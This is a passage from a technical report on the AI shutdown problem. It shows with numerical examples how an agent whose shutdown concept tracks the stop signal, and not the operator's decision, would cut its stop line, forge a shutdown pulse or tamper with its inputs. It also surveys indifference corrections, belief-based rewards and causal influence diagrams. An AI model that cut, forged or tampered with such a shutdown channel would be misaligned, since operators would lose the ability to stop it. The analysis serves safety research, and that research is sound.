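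An agent can also reach a tie without an audit, if it models how its record was produced. The odds of 8 × 10¹⁰ to 1 rest on the assumption that each label directly records the shutdown event, with random errors. An agent that knows about the stop line can instead consider the hypothesis that shutdown is the operators' decision but the record shows the signal. That hypothesis predicts all 1,000 labels, including the four faults, and so does the hypothesis that shutdown is the signal and the record shows it. Ordinary methods of learning from labels don't separate the concept from the labelling process in this way. Arbital suggests rules that might do so, by confining everything the AI infers about the labeller to the part of its model that represents her.

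### The message and what it refers to

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that no observation could settle such a tie in favour of the intended concept. It considers an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observation, and concludes that the agent can never separate a message from what the message refers to. If people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them.

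In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could model its reward as the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or as the number the camera reads, which is the proximal model. Both fit everything that has happened so far. But if the agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent can't run an equivalent test against the proximal model, because its reward always arrives through the camera. Cohen stipulates that the box is right, so the problem does not come from a badly chosen measure of how good the world is.

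Cohen's argument that an advanced agent will adopt the proximal model has four assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of finding out which hypothesis is true.
- Its prior, meaning the odds it gives each hypothesis before looking at the evidence, does not strongly favour the distal model.
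- Experiments are cheap.

A further assumption, that the agent could secure lasting control of the camera, concerns the payoff from tampering.

University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives Cohen's reason for the assumption about hypotheses. If people can think of possible sources of reward, a very advanced agent can be expected to notice them too. Cohen doesn't regard the assumptions as inevitable, because he has built an agent that does not plan the way he assumes.

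### From reward to shutdown

In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Michael Cohen*, Cohen extends the claim beyond reward to any physical system that people set up to produce observations, if the agent's program treats those observations as informative about its goal. Whether a stop line is such a system depends on how the agent uses it. If the agent's rule already refers to the operators' decision, the agent uses the line only as evidence of that decision, and a pulse that the agent sent is not evidence of it. If the agent uses the line to learn what "shutdown" means, it treats the same pulse as a new example of shutdown.

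An ontological shift can move an agent from the first of these uses to the second. While the old concept worked, the agent didn't need to work out what its rule referred to. Once the concept has no clear counterpart in the new ontology, the record of stop signals becomes evidence about what the rule means, and Cohen's argument then applies.

The assumption about forming hypotheses carries over easily, since the shift gives the agent several candidates. The assumptions about planning and about experiments doing little harm matter less. The box and the camera had never disagreed, so Cohen's agent had to create a disagreement. A shutdown record can already contain unplanned disagreements, such as the four faults in the worked example. Deliberate experiments would also do more harm here, because a test pulse would halt the agent and a disconnected line might make it ignore a real order.

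The assumption about priors is harder to assess. Cohen thinks it would fail for a program that only plays chess, because the model "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than one containing a planet, a computer and a way to interfere with the computer. But an agent that must understand cameras and computers to do its work can represent the proximal model with little added complexity. The same is true of an agent that works in an office and has learned how its own stop line operates. The signal is also a simpler concept than the decision.

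The interviewers on Hear This Idea raise a different objection, taken from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training selects behaviour that earned reward, but the resulting system may never think about reward at all. An agent might likewise never compare concepts with its record and just keep whatever concept training produced. Cohen replies that, to do well across varied tasks, an agent has to learn about its goal as it goes, and that agents which settle on one of several equally good hypotheses will be less capable. He discusses a game in which a star always appears at the right of the screen, so an agent may learn to go right. The objection weakens the prediction that agents will adopt the signal, but it gives no reason to expect them to adopt the decision instead, since an agent that never checks its concept could have settled on either.

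### Ends and means in reward learning

The same ambiguity arises when a system tries to infer what a person wants from their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If an assistant treats vegetables as an end in themselves, it will cook more of them, even though Alice might have preferred a healthier ice cream.

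In their notation, r is the reward a state provides in itself, and V is its value, which also takes account of the rewards it leads to. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

where β is above 0 and at most 1. They then construct an environment with three states. A common state gives a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. Next comes a means, which gives −1, and then an end, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The agent can pass through the means or stay there as long as it likes.

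Suppose M is 100 and the agent needs 1,000 steps on average to leave the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns about 0.1 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means 5 instead of −1. Under this reward, staying at the means earns 5 per step, while going round the circuit earns only about 0.1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight conflation has this effect if M is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave.

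They also show how conflation can arise from ordinary data. A common method assumes that people choose between short sequences of events according to the rewards within each sequence. If people actually consider where each sequence leads, and the data consist of comparisons between single steps, the method learns V in place of r. This can happen even with sensible choices and unlimited data, because the method's assumption about what people base their choices on is wrong. A shutdown record can mislead similarly, because it shows when a signal arrived but not whether the signal mattered for its own sake.

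The proof about slight conflation covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition to be too strict for real environments. They found a similar pattern in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent must climb a ladder on its way to a key. Agents trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that an agent could treat steps towards its own shutdown as ends in themselves, and might then stay on to keep taking them.

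### Priors that favour the decision

Designers could try to counter the bias with a prior that favours simple causes near the start of the chain. For the uncorrected record of 1,000 intervals, this preference would have to exceed 36 bits. It would also have to grow with the record, to about 360 bits for 10,000 intervals with the same rate of faults. If the labels were correct, or if the agent kept its concept separate from the labelling process, even a slight preference would be enough.

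It is hard to write down a preference that picks out the decision. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent whose world models are penalised for the memory they use. The penalty should lead the agent to reject models in which its reward depends on its effects outside its room, because tracking the outside world takes more memory. A prior could remove a whole class of dangerous hypotheses in this way. For shutdown, however, a memory penalty might remove the decision first, because a model of the operators takes more memory than a model of a voltage.

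A more direct ban, discussed on Arbital, would let the AI learn only a simple relation between the object and the label, one that doesn't pass through the labeller's mind or hand. Yudkowsky worries that the AI could still learn the banned concept indirectly, through properties of strawberries so intricate that they in effect describe what fools the labeller. An agent could likewise define "decision" by so many details of posture, timing and finger pressure that it was really predicting the pulse. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and suggests capping the complexity of the concept once the AI has learned it well enough.

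Christiano and colleagues examined several penalties of this kind and found a counterexample to each. A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator only if the translation is simpler than the whole model of a person that the human simulator has to contain. The translation gets longer as the AI's world model grows, while the model of a person stays the same size, so the penalty can end up favouring the human simulator. A penalty on computing time can fail for a similar reason.

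"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers a penalty on using results that the AI computes late, such as its prediction of what the camera will show. In the paper's counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Before the AI has worked out whether the theft happens, it can tell that a person will believe the diamond is safe. A broken stop line creates the same problem, because the agent may know that no signal can arrive tomorrow long before it can predict whether the operators will decide to stop it.

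Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals for making a system report what it knows, and gives counterexamples to the main families. One was to penalise answers that change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until one attempt fits between two frames. The human simulator suddenly changes its answer, while the direct translator doesn't. Gradually weakening a stop signal until the agent's sensor misses it would expose a signal-based concept in the same way. But the penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the AI's internal description may not provide one. If it describes the world in sentences, for example, adding the word "not" barely changes the description but greatly changes what it describes.

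These counterexamples are deliberately worst cases. They show that a penalty can fail in a coherently described world, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Staying close to past cases, and asking

Another approach, which Arbital calls conservatism, is to keep the agent close to examples it has already seen. If a person always bought strawberries at a particular supermarket, the AI should buy the same brand there. A conservative agent would not count a pulse that it had generated as a shutdown, because a person had pressed the button in every previous case.

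The thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* considers an agent that learns with help from a mentor and assumes the worst about what it doesn't know. It proves that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably avoid causing any given new kind of event that the mentor would never cause. Such pessimism could stop an agent from pressing its own button, but it doesn't determine how the agent should classify a fault that it did not cause. In the record of 1,000 intervals, the operators decided to stop the agent twice while the line was broken, and both intervals are labelled "not stopped". Until an audit corrects those labels, an agent that follows precedent will keep working the next time the line breaks.

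The agent could also ask the operators what they meant. Arbital recommends that it describe hypothetical cases in words or in detail rather than try them out, because trials favour the downstream concept. It could ask, "If you had decided to stop me and the line was dead, should I have stopped?" The answer would cover a case that the record might not contain.

The agent's concept could still be "whatever the operators would say". But the operators are less likely to say something they don't mean if the question includes all the relevant facts. Their answers are less useful if the agent omits some of those facts or influences what they say. The agent must also treat an answer as information about its rule, because if it only tries to predict their answers, the operators become just another source of labels.

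### What else the old concept did

Fitting the labels uses only part of what the agent knows about its old concept. The old item "the operators stop me" also played a role in the agent's predictions, so rescuing the concept can include looking for a new item that plays the same role.

Suppose the agent used its old concept to predict what the operators would do next. The four faulty intervals would then count as evidence for the decision, because the operators try again when a press fails and restart the agent when someone presses the button by accident. In each faulty interval, a replacement concept that follows the decision gives their actual behaviour a probability of 99%, and one that follows the signal gives it 1%. Together, the four intervals favour the decision by 99⁴ to 1, or about 10⁸ to 1.

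That is still less than the 8 × 10¹⁰ to 1 by which the uncorrected labels favour the signal. But decisions usually have several consequences. For example, operators whose press failed might also call an engineer. If each interval offered a second, independent prediction of the same strength, the decision would lead overall by about 100,000 to 1. Evidence from several channels, such as voice and button, could add to the lead. However, if the agent had used the old concept only to predict when its own work would end, this method would favour the signal, because the signal predicts that better.

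Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar way to locate the concept of a diamond in an unfamiliar world model. A search could look for something rare, hard and sparkly that comes from the earth's mantle, and people could check the result against other facts they know about diamonds. It is difficult to specify the search so that it excludes the human simulator, which also gives answers that people find consistent. *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human* proposes to build the test into training by making the AI use human concepts for its own predictions. A human simulator would discard information that the AI needs, so the AI's predictions would be worse. Likewise, if an agent had to predict its operators' behaviour through its concept of shutdown, and that concept had attached to the signal, its predictions would be worse whenever the line broke.

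### Why the error can appear late

The signal fits the record better than the decision only if the agent knows when the two disagreed. An agent with a crude model of people can't tell a deliberate press from a slip, and doesn't learn about decisions that never reached it. As far as it can tell, the operators' decisions and the stop signals coincided in all 1,000 intervals, so both concepts fit equally well.

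As the agent comes to understand the operators better, it discovers the disagreements. The first raises the odds in favour of the signal to about 1,000 to 1, the second to about 700,000 to 1, and all four together to 8 × 10¹⁰ to 1. An agent that keeps scoring concepts against uncorrected labels will therefore have more reason to favour the signal over the decision as it gets better at recognising decisions. Yudkowsky suggests on Arbital that such a case may be a "context disaster", in which a design that worked during development fails once the AI becomes capable enough.

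The difference may take even longer to show in behaviour. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator answers correctly as long as a weak AI chooses the actions, because people can still follow what is happening. It gives wrong answers once a stronger AI finds plans whose effects people can't see on camera. An agent with a signal-based concept of shutdown would also behave as intended most of the time, because the signal usually follows the decision. Once the agent understands its operators and its own wiring well enough to send or suppress the signal, it can make the signal differ from the decision whenever it chooses.

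## How a concept tied to the signal makes tampering worthwhile

An agent that can make the stop signal differ from the operator's decision has a reason to do so only if it expects to score better that way. That depends largely on whether its concept of shutdown refers to the signal or to the decision. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

### Cutting the line

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that an operator will decide to stop the agent. While the signal line is intact, a signal reaches the agent exactly when she decides to stop it. Before she decides, the agent can cut the line, which saves a little power and raises the value of its finished task from 10 to 10.1.

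If no shutdown event occurs, the agent scores the task's value if it works and 0 if it stops. If a shutdown event occurs, it scores 10 if it stops and 0 if it keeps running, regardless of how much power it has saved.

An agent with a signal-based concept expects to score 10 if it leaves the line alone, because stopping when the signal arrives and working when it doesn't both score 10. If it cuts the line, no signal can arrive, so by its own concept no shutdown event can occur. It would then work to the end and score 10.1, so it cuts the line.

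An agent with a decision-based concept also expects 10 from leaving the line alone. If it cuts the line, the operator still decides to stop it three times in ten, but the agent no longer finds out. The best it can do is keep working, which scores 10.1 if she has not decided and 0 if she has:

0.7 × 10.1 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.07

Stopping as a precaution would score only 3. The decision-based agent leaves the line alone.

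Neither agent minds being shut down, and each stops whenever it believes a shutdown event has occurred. The signal-based agent cuts the line for a gain of 0.1, and would do so for a gain of 0.001, because by its own concept of shutdown it loses nothing.

The two agents also respond differently to a line that someone else has broken. The signal-based agent expects 10 whether or not the line works, so it has no reason to repair the line. The decision-based agent expects 7 with a broken line and 10 with a working one, so it would give up almost 3 to have the line repaired. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that tends to repair a broken button, and the decision-based concept produces this tendency without a separate rule about repairs.

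This protection is limited because the decision-based agent keeps the line only for the information it carries, which is less useful when the operator is unlikely to decide to stop the agent. If the probability of that decision falls below about 1%, the agent will also cut the line to gain 0.1. Designers can lower this threshold by penalizing disobedience more heavily. If running on after a shutdown event scores −1,000 instead of 0, the threshold drops to about 1 in 10,000. The same penalty has no effect on the signal-based agent, which never runs on after a signal and still expects 10.1 from cutting the line.

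### Forging the signal

Now suppose the designers make stopping after a shutdown event worth 12, perhaps to make sure the agent obeys, and the agent can also send a pulse down its own line. Leaving the line alone is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6 to either agent. The signal-based agent can get 12 by forging the signal and stopping, so it switches itself off when nobody has asked it to.

The decision-based agent gains nothing by forging a pulse, because a forged pulse does not create a decision. If it forges the signal and stops, it scores 12 only when the operator has also decided on shutdown, for an average of 3.6. If it forges the signal and keeps working, its own pulse hides the operator's, and its expected score is only 7.

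The table shows the most that each agent can expect after each action.

| Concept and score for stopping | Leave the line | Cut it | Forge a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-based, 10 | 10 | **10.1** | 10 |
| Decision-based, 10 | **10** | 7.07 | 7 |
| Signal-based, 12 | 10.6 | 10.1 | **12** |
| Decision-based, 12 | **10.6** | 7.07 | 7 |

Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents whose trigger is an observation. If the score for stopping is too low, the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to cause it. For example, if cutting the line lowered the signal-based agent's score by 1 instead of raising it by 0.1, the agent would still cut it whenever the score for stopping was less than about 6.7.

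The first remedy is to make stopping worth as much as the best result available without a press. This works if tampering lowers the agent's payoff, but in the example tampering saves power, and the best result without a press is 10.1. If stopping is also worth 10.1, the signal-based agent expects 10.1 from either cutting the line or forging a signal, but only 10.03 from leaving the line alone.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* calls an event "unriggable" if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. In the example, the operator's decision is unriggable because its probability is 0.3 whatever the agent does to the line, but the signal is riggable because the agent can set its probability to 0 or 1.

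The paper illustrates the danger of riggable events with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If its reward depends only on checking ages, it gives wristbands to people who look old enough. If its reward also depends on serving drinks, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks later. The wristband is a proximal correlate of the customer's age, and the robot controls who gets one.

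### When an agent prevents or causes the press

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a result that covers more kinds of agent. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Trying to prevent a press makes it less likely, and trying to cause one makes it more likely. A press shuts the agent down immediately. Under certain conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

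Thorstad restates the conditions, of which there are six:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It does not care how probability is divided between outcomes that it ranks equally.
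- It plans by predicting what it will choose later.
- It does not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the results.

These conditions do not require the agent to maximise expected utility. Thornley argues in two further theorems that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other, and that patient agents will make sacrifices now to prevent or cause a later press, with more patient agents making larger sacrifices.

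The theorem also assumes that the agent's choice changes only the probability of a press, not what the agent can expect once a press has or hasn't happened. This holds for a signal-based agent with no side benefits from tampering, because a missing signal means the same to it whether or not it cut the line. It does not hold for a decision-based agent. If the line is intact, silence means that the operator has not decided, and the agent can expect 10. If the agent has cut the line, there is a 30% chance that she has decided despite the silence, and the agent can expect only 7.07. The theorem therefore does not predict that a decision-based agent will tamper with the line, though it could still apply to the decision itself if the agent can influence what the operator decides.

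Thorstad objects to the conclusions people draw from the theorem, using the example of a dog that picks up something unpleasant and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but also has a conditional preference to drop it if its owner asks. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working, but also prefer to stop if someone tells it to.

Both agents in the example have this kind of conditional preference, since each would rather stop than keep running after a shutdown event. But the signal-based agent may still cut the line, just as a dog that always drops things when it hears the command may still learn to run out of earshot.

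### Agents that aim at shutdown

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, with a useful task as its second-best option. The AI would work in a weak sandbox, a closed computing environment, with an off switch just outside. An AI that could not break out would do the task, while one capable enough to be dangerous would break out and switch itself off.

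Conitzer asks whether such an AI should aim at pressing the button or at being shut down. If it aims at pressing the button, it might find a way to press it and keep running. It could then gather resources to make sure it really had pressed the button, or press it again and again. If it aims at being shut down, it might achieve this in some terrible way, such as blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests combining the two into the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

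Combining conditions helps when an AI is trying to satisfy them, because each extra condition rules out some shortcuts. It does not help when an agent has to stop whenever a shutdown event occurs. Suppose a shutdown event requires both a decision and a signal, and stopping is worth 10. The agent can prevent a shutdown event by cutting the signal line, and it expects 10.1 if it does and 10 if it doesn't. Suppose instead that either a decision or a signal is enough, and stopping is worth 12. The agent can then forge the signal and get 12 instead of 10.6. In both cases the combined concept gives the agent a reason to tamper, which a concept based only on the decision would not.

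### The indifference correction

If designers set the score for stopping in advance, it can become wrong as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is indifferent to shutdown until it wins the lottery and has more to lose by stopping. They therefore examine a variant of a method by Stuart Armstrong, which calculates the adjustment from the agent's own expectations.

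They write U_N for the utility function of the ordinary task and U_S for the one that rewards shutting down. For a first action a₁, an observation o and a second action a₂, the agent's full utility is

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if o is not in Press

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o is in Press

where the indifference correction is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | O ∉ Press; a₁] − E[U_S | O ∈ Press; a₁]

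Here E is the agent's expected value, given that it takes a₁ and that the condition after the bar holds. The first term adds what the agent would have expected without a press. The second subtracts what it expects from U_S after a press. So for any first action, the agent expects the same total whether or not a press occurs.

If stopping is worth 12 and the line is intact, the correction is 10 − 12 = −2, which removes the bonus that made forging attractive. The correction does not stop the signal-based agent from cutting the line, because the corrected value of any first action is what the agent expects from its task if no press occurs, which is 10 for leaving the line alone and 10.1 for cutting it.

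The correction might work if it referred to the operator's decision instead of the observation. The calculation for each action follows, with stopping again worth 10.

| First action | Task score if she has not decided | Shutdown score if she has | Correction | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the line | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 + 0) = 10 |
| Cut the line | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 | 0.7 × 10.1 + 0.3 × (0 + 10.1) = 10.1 |

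The decision-based agent now cuts the line too. Without the correction, it expected only 7.07 from cutting, because it would keep running after a decision it could not detect. The correction fully offsets the effect of that failure. So an agent whose concept refers to the right event can still tamper with the signal if its designers calculate the correction separately for each action.

Soares and colleagues prove that the corrected agent prefers an action that is even slightly better for the task, no matter how much that action damages its ability to shut down. In their example, an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey the shutdown button. Arbital attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which gives the agent a larger correction when it is less prepared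 for shutdown.

Designers could instead calculate the correction once, for an intact line, and apply it to every action. In the example it would be 0, so the decision-based agent would again compare 10 with 7.07 and leave the line alone. A fixed correction can become wrong, as in the lottery example, but the error matters less to whether the agent cuts the line. If the task became worth 20, the decision-based agent would expect 17 from leaving the line and 14.07 from cutting it, so it would still leave the line alone, although it would now prefer that the operator not decide to stop it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later variant called causal indifference, in which the agent prepares for a stop instruction but plans as though it could not affect whether one comes.

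A decision-based concept does help with another fault in the correction. In the coin example, the task is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and the agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails. The agent expects 5 if it only watches and 10 if it builds the arm, because with the arm the button stays unpressed only on heads. It acts as though pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. If the correction refers to the operators' decision instead, the arm doesn't affect that decision, and the agent expects 5 with or without it. The fault would return if the agent could provoke the operators into deciding to stop it whenever the coin landed tails. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to press its own button might commit to destructive acts to provoke them.

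### A separate score for keeping the switch working

Nayebi (2025) argues in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward function can remove these incentives in every environment. The proof adds an action called REWIRE, which replaces all the agent's later rewards with a number more than twice as large as any it could otherwise receive. Suppose ordinary work earns at most 1 per step, and the agent discounts each later step by a further 10%. Ordinary work is then worth at most 10 in total, while rewiring the reward to 2.1 per step is worth 21, so an agent that maximises its total reward will always rewire if it can.

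This result applies to agents that value whatever reward they receive. An agent that judged the future by its current reward function would gain nothing by changing the number. REWIRE is thus an extreme case of forging a signal, and it works for the same reason.

Nayebi's proposal replaces the single reward with five separate scores, each with a larger weight than the next:

1. waiting for human approval
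2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The score for the switch penalises any action that changes the agent's estimate of the probability that the switch works. Nayebi proves that, for a single round of interaction, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working and sends only true messages. If the agent has to learn the scores from data, the bound on its probability of failure grows in proportion to the errors in the scores and in its planning.

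With task values of up to 10.1, the proof's conditions would require weighting the switch more than 20 times as heavily as the task. In the example, the agent would then lose more than 20 and gain 0.1 by cutting a working line, so even a signal-based agent would leave the line intact.

Soares and colleagues were sceptical of penalties for blocking a shutdown button, because they expected an agent with a reason to block it to search for methods the penalty did not cover. Nayebi's score partly answers this by measuring whether the switch still works instead of listing forbidden methods. But the agent still needs the right concept of a working switch. In Nayebi's model, a switch works if the agent shuts down after the human replies "off". If the agent equates that reply with a pulse on the line, it could disconnect the operator's button from the line and still count the switch as working, because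 a pulse would still shut it down.

### Causal influence diagrams

A diagram can show without numbers why the two concepts give different incentives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what. Dotted arrows lead into the agent's decisions and show what it knows when it makes them.

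An event is an instrumental goal for an agent if the agent can cause it and it would increase the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues use two rules to find such goals in a diagram. First, an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Second, if every path from an observation to a reward passes through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative.

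A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another, and the effect may be zero in a particular case.

Everitt and colleagues apply this method to input tampering, in which an agent changes the relation between the facts and the data that its reward function receives. One of their examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. They write the observation at each step as

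Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θᴼₜ describes how the state produces the observation. Tampering means pushing Θᴼₜ outside the range that the designers intended. The path that matters is

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

The agent's first action changes how the state produces the next observation, and the reward depends on that observation.

In their example, an agent on a grid is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. It sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Two special squares let it add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Their Claim 6 is that a standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximise the reward it receives, may have an instrumental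 goal to tamper with its inputs in this way.

Claim 7 is that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, then some reward function based on the complete record of the agent's actions and observations avoids the problem. On the grid, such a function could reward the agent only for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. For the stop line, it could give no reward to an agent that had ever cut the line. Everitt and colleagues consider such a function impractical, because designers who could specify the right behaviour so exactly could program it directly.

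### The diagram for a stop line

In a diagram of the stop line, the agent first decides whether to cut the line. The reading depends on the state of the line and on whether the operator has decided to stop the agent. The agent sees the reading and then decides whether to stop. For a signal-based agent, the score depends directly on the reading, which gives the path

cut → line → reading → score

This has the same form as the path in the grid example. For a decision-based agent, there is no arrow from the reading to the score. An arrow runs from the operator's decision to the score instead, and the only path from the line to the score is

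line → reading → stop or continue → score

This path passes through the agent's own later decision. Under the second rule, the agent's only reason to influence the reading is to make it more informative about the operator's decision, so the decision-based agent would give up some of its score to repair the line. The agent has a separate reason to cut the line, because doing so saves power and that saving raises the score directly. The indifference correction adds another direct path from action to score when designers calculate it separately for each action.

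Carey and Everitt draw the shutdown problem as a similar diagram, in which the agent's first action can affect a human's request to stop. They call an agent obedient if it would be certain to shut down when someone intervenes in the model to set the request to "stop". An agent that has cut the line fails this test because the request no longer reaches it. If the designers mistakenly defined the test using the signal instead of the request, the same agent would pass, because the intervention would put a signal on the agent's side of the cut.

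Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with a reason to seek information might forcefully interrogate its user. This risk applies to the decision-based agent in the example, which would give up almost 3 to learn what the operator had decided. Nothing in its score limits how it finds out.

An agent that tracks the decision behind the signal may also be wrong about what a signal means. If it believes that more than half of all signals are accidents, it will expect to score better by continuing to run after a signal, when a signal-based agent would stop. It never observes a decision directly, so it has no simple way to correct this belief. Everitt and colleagues describe the same difficulty for agents that try to learn the intended reward function from user feedback. Because the agent never observes the intended reward, its designers have to specify how the feedback relates to that reward.

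### Rewards based on beliefs

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a different remedy for input tampering, which is to calculate an agent's reward from what its world model implies about the world. The paper considers Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. An agent whose reward depends on its observations can use the box to give itself the highest possible reward. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates the remedy with a person who cares about his dogs' well-being. He judges it by his mental model of them, so he avoids delusions that would make the model inaccurate.

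Everitt and colleagues call these belief-based rewards. A belief state summarizes everything the agent has observed and done, for example as a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world. In the grid example, an agent with a belief-based reward would gain nothing from fake diamonds, because it would know it had put them there. The agent can also remove the fakes and see the grid clearly again, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict its future observations.

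For the stop line, the reward could depend on the agent's belief about whether the operator has decided to stop it. If the agent cuts the line, that belief stays at 0.3 and the agent expects 7.07, so it leaves the line alone.

The remedy fails if the reward depends instead on the agent's belief about the signal. After cutting the line, the agent correctly believes that no signal has arrived. A belief-based reward therefore has no delusion to prevent, and the agent still expects 10.1. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the related point that basing utility on the state of the world does not guarantee that an agent will avoid deluding itself, because some such utility functions reward delusion directly.

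A belief-based reward also requires the agent to represent the operator's decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict observations benefits from representing a fact only if a future observation could reveal it. Operators who press again after a failed press provide such evidence. But if the line is their only way to reach the agent and it breaks permanently, their decisions will never affect anything the agent observes, and the agent's model can stop representing them without predicting any worse.

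### When the encoding changes

The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world. An agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1, and its present model represents this as (0.9, 0.1). Another model might list the states in the opposite order and represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches models but keeps the same reward function, the function will encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

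Suppose state 1 is "the operator has decided to stop me", and the reward function uses the first number in the agent's belief as the probability of that state. An agent that is 90% sure she has decided this expects a reward of 9 for stopping and 1 for continuing. After the model changes, the reward function takes the same belief to mean a 10% chance. The rewards are now 1 for stopping and 9 for continuing, so the agent continues even when it is nearly sure that she wants it to stop.

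Everitt and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to deal with such changes. An agent that takes into account that its future choices will depend on its future model may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model (Claim 8). An agent that instead plans as though its present model would guide all its later choices has no instrumental goal to influence its future model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

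Claim 9 rules out one reason for tampering, but the reward function can still become inaccurate when the model changes through ordinary learning. Everitt and colleagues say belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. An agent of the kind in Claim 8 could protect the reward function by refusing to learn, but it would never find out how its operators or its stop line work.

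The agent could instead learn a new model for planning and keep the old one just to calculate its reward. This would bring back the original problem. The old model doesn't include a line that could break, so under that model a silent stop input means the agent is still at work. The new model does include the line, so the agent can use it to discover that cutting the line leaves the old model's belief unchanged and raises the score to 10.1.

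Everitt and colleagues mention the remaining option, which is to update the reward function whenever the model changes. This is easy in their example because both models contain the same two states in a different order. After an ontological shift, the new belief state may have no entry for the old item, so a person or the agent must decide which new entries the reward function should read. If the agent goes by its record of past stops and chooses the pulse, its belief-based reward will favour cutting the line. Belief-based rewards can therefore protect a decision-based concept while the model stays the same, but an ontological shift removes that protection when the agent has to rescue the concept.

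## Whether the concept should refer to a decision, to consent or to an utterance

So far, this report has used "the operator's decision" as if only one thing lay behind the signal. But an operator can want an agent off without deciding to stop it, decide to stop it without saying so, or say "stop" without meaning it. Whoever rebuilds the shutdown concept therefore has to choose whether it should refer to what the operator wants, decides or says.

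### Six candidates

The weakest candidate is a passing wish, as when an operator irritated by a robot's noise wants it off and forgets about it a moment later. A decision is the event of settling whether to turn the agent off, and a settled intention is the state that follows and lasts until she drops it. Consent to the agent's continuing is a permission, so the shutdown event would be the end of that permission. An instruction is an act she directs at the agent, usually in words. The last candidate is what she would endorse if she knew more and thought longer.

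The table shows whether each candidate would count five hard cases as shutdown events.

| Candidate | She has decided but not spoken | She says "stop" in jest | A thief forces her to say "stop" | She says "Stop, no, carry on" | A committee votes 3–2 to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
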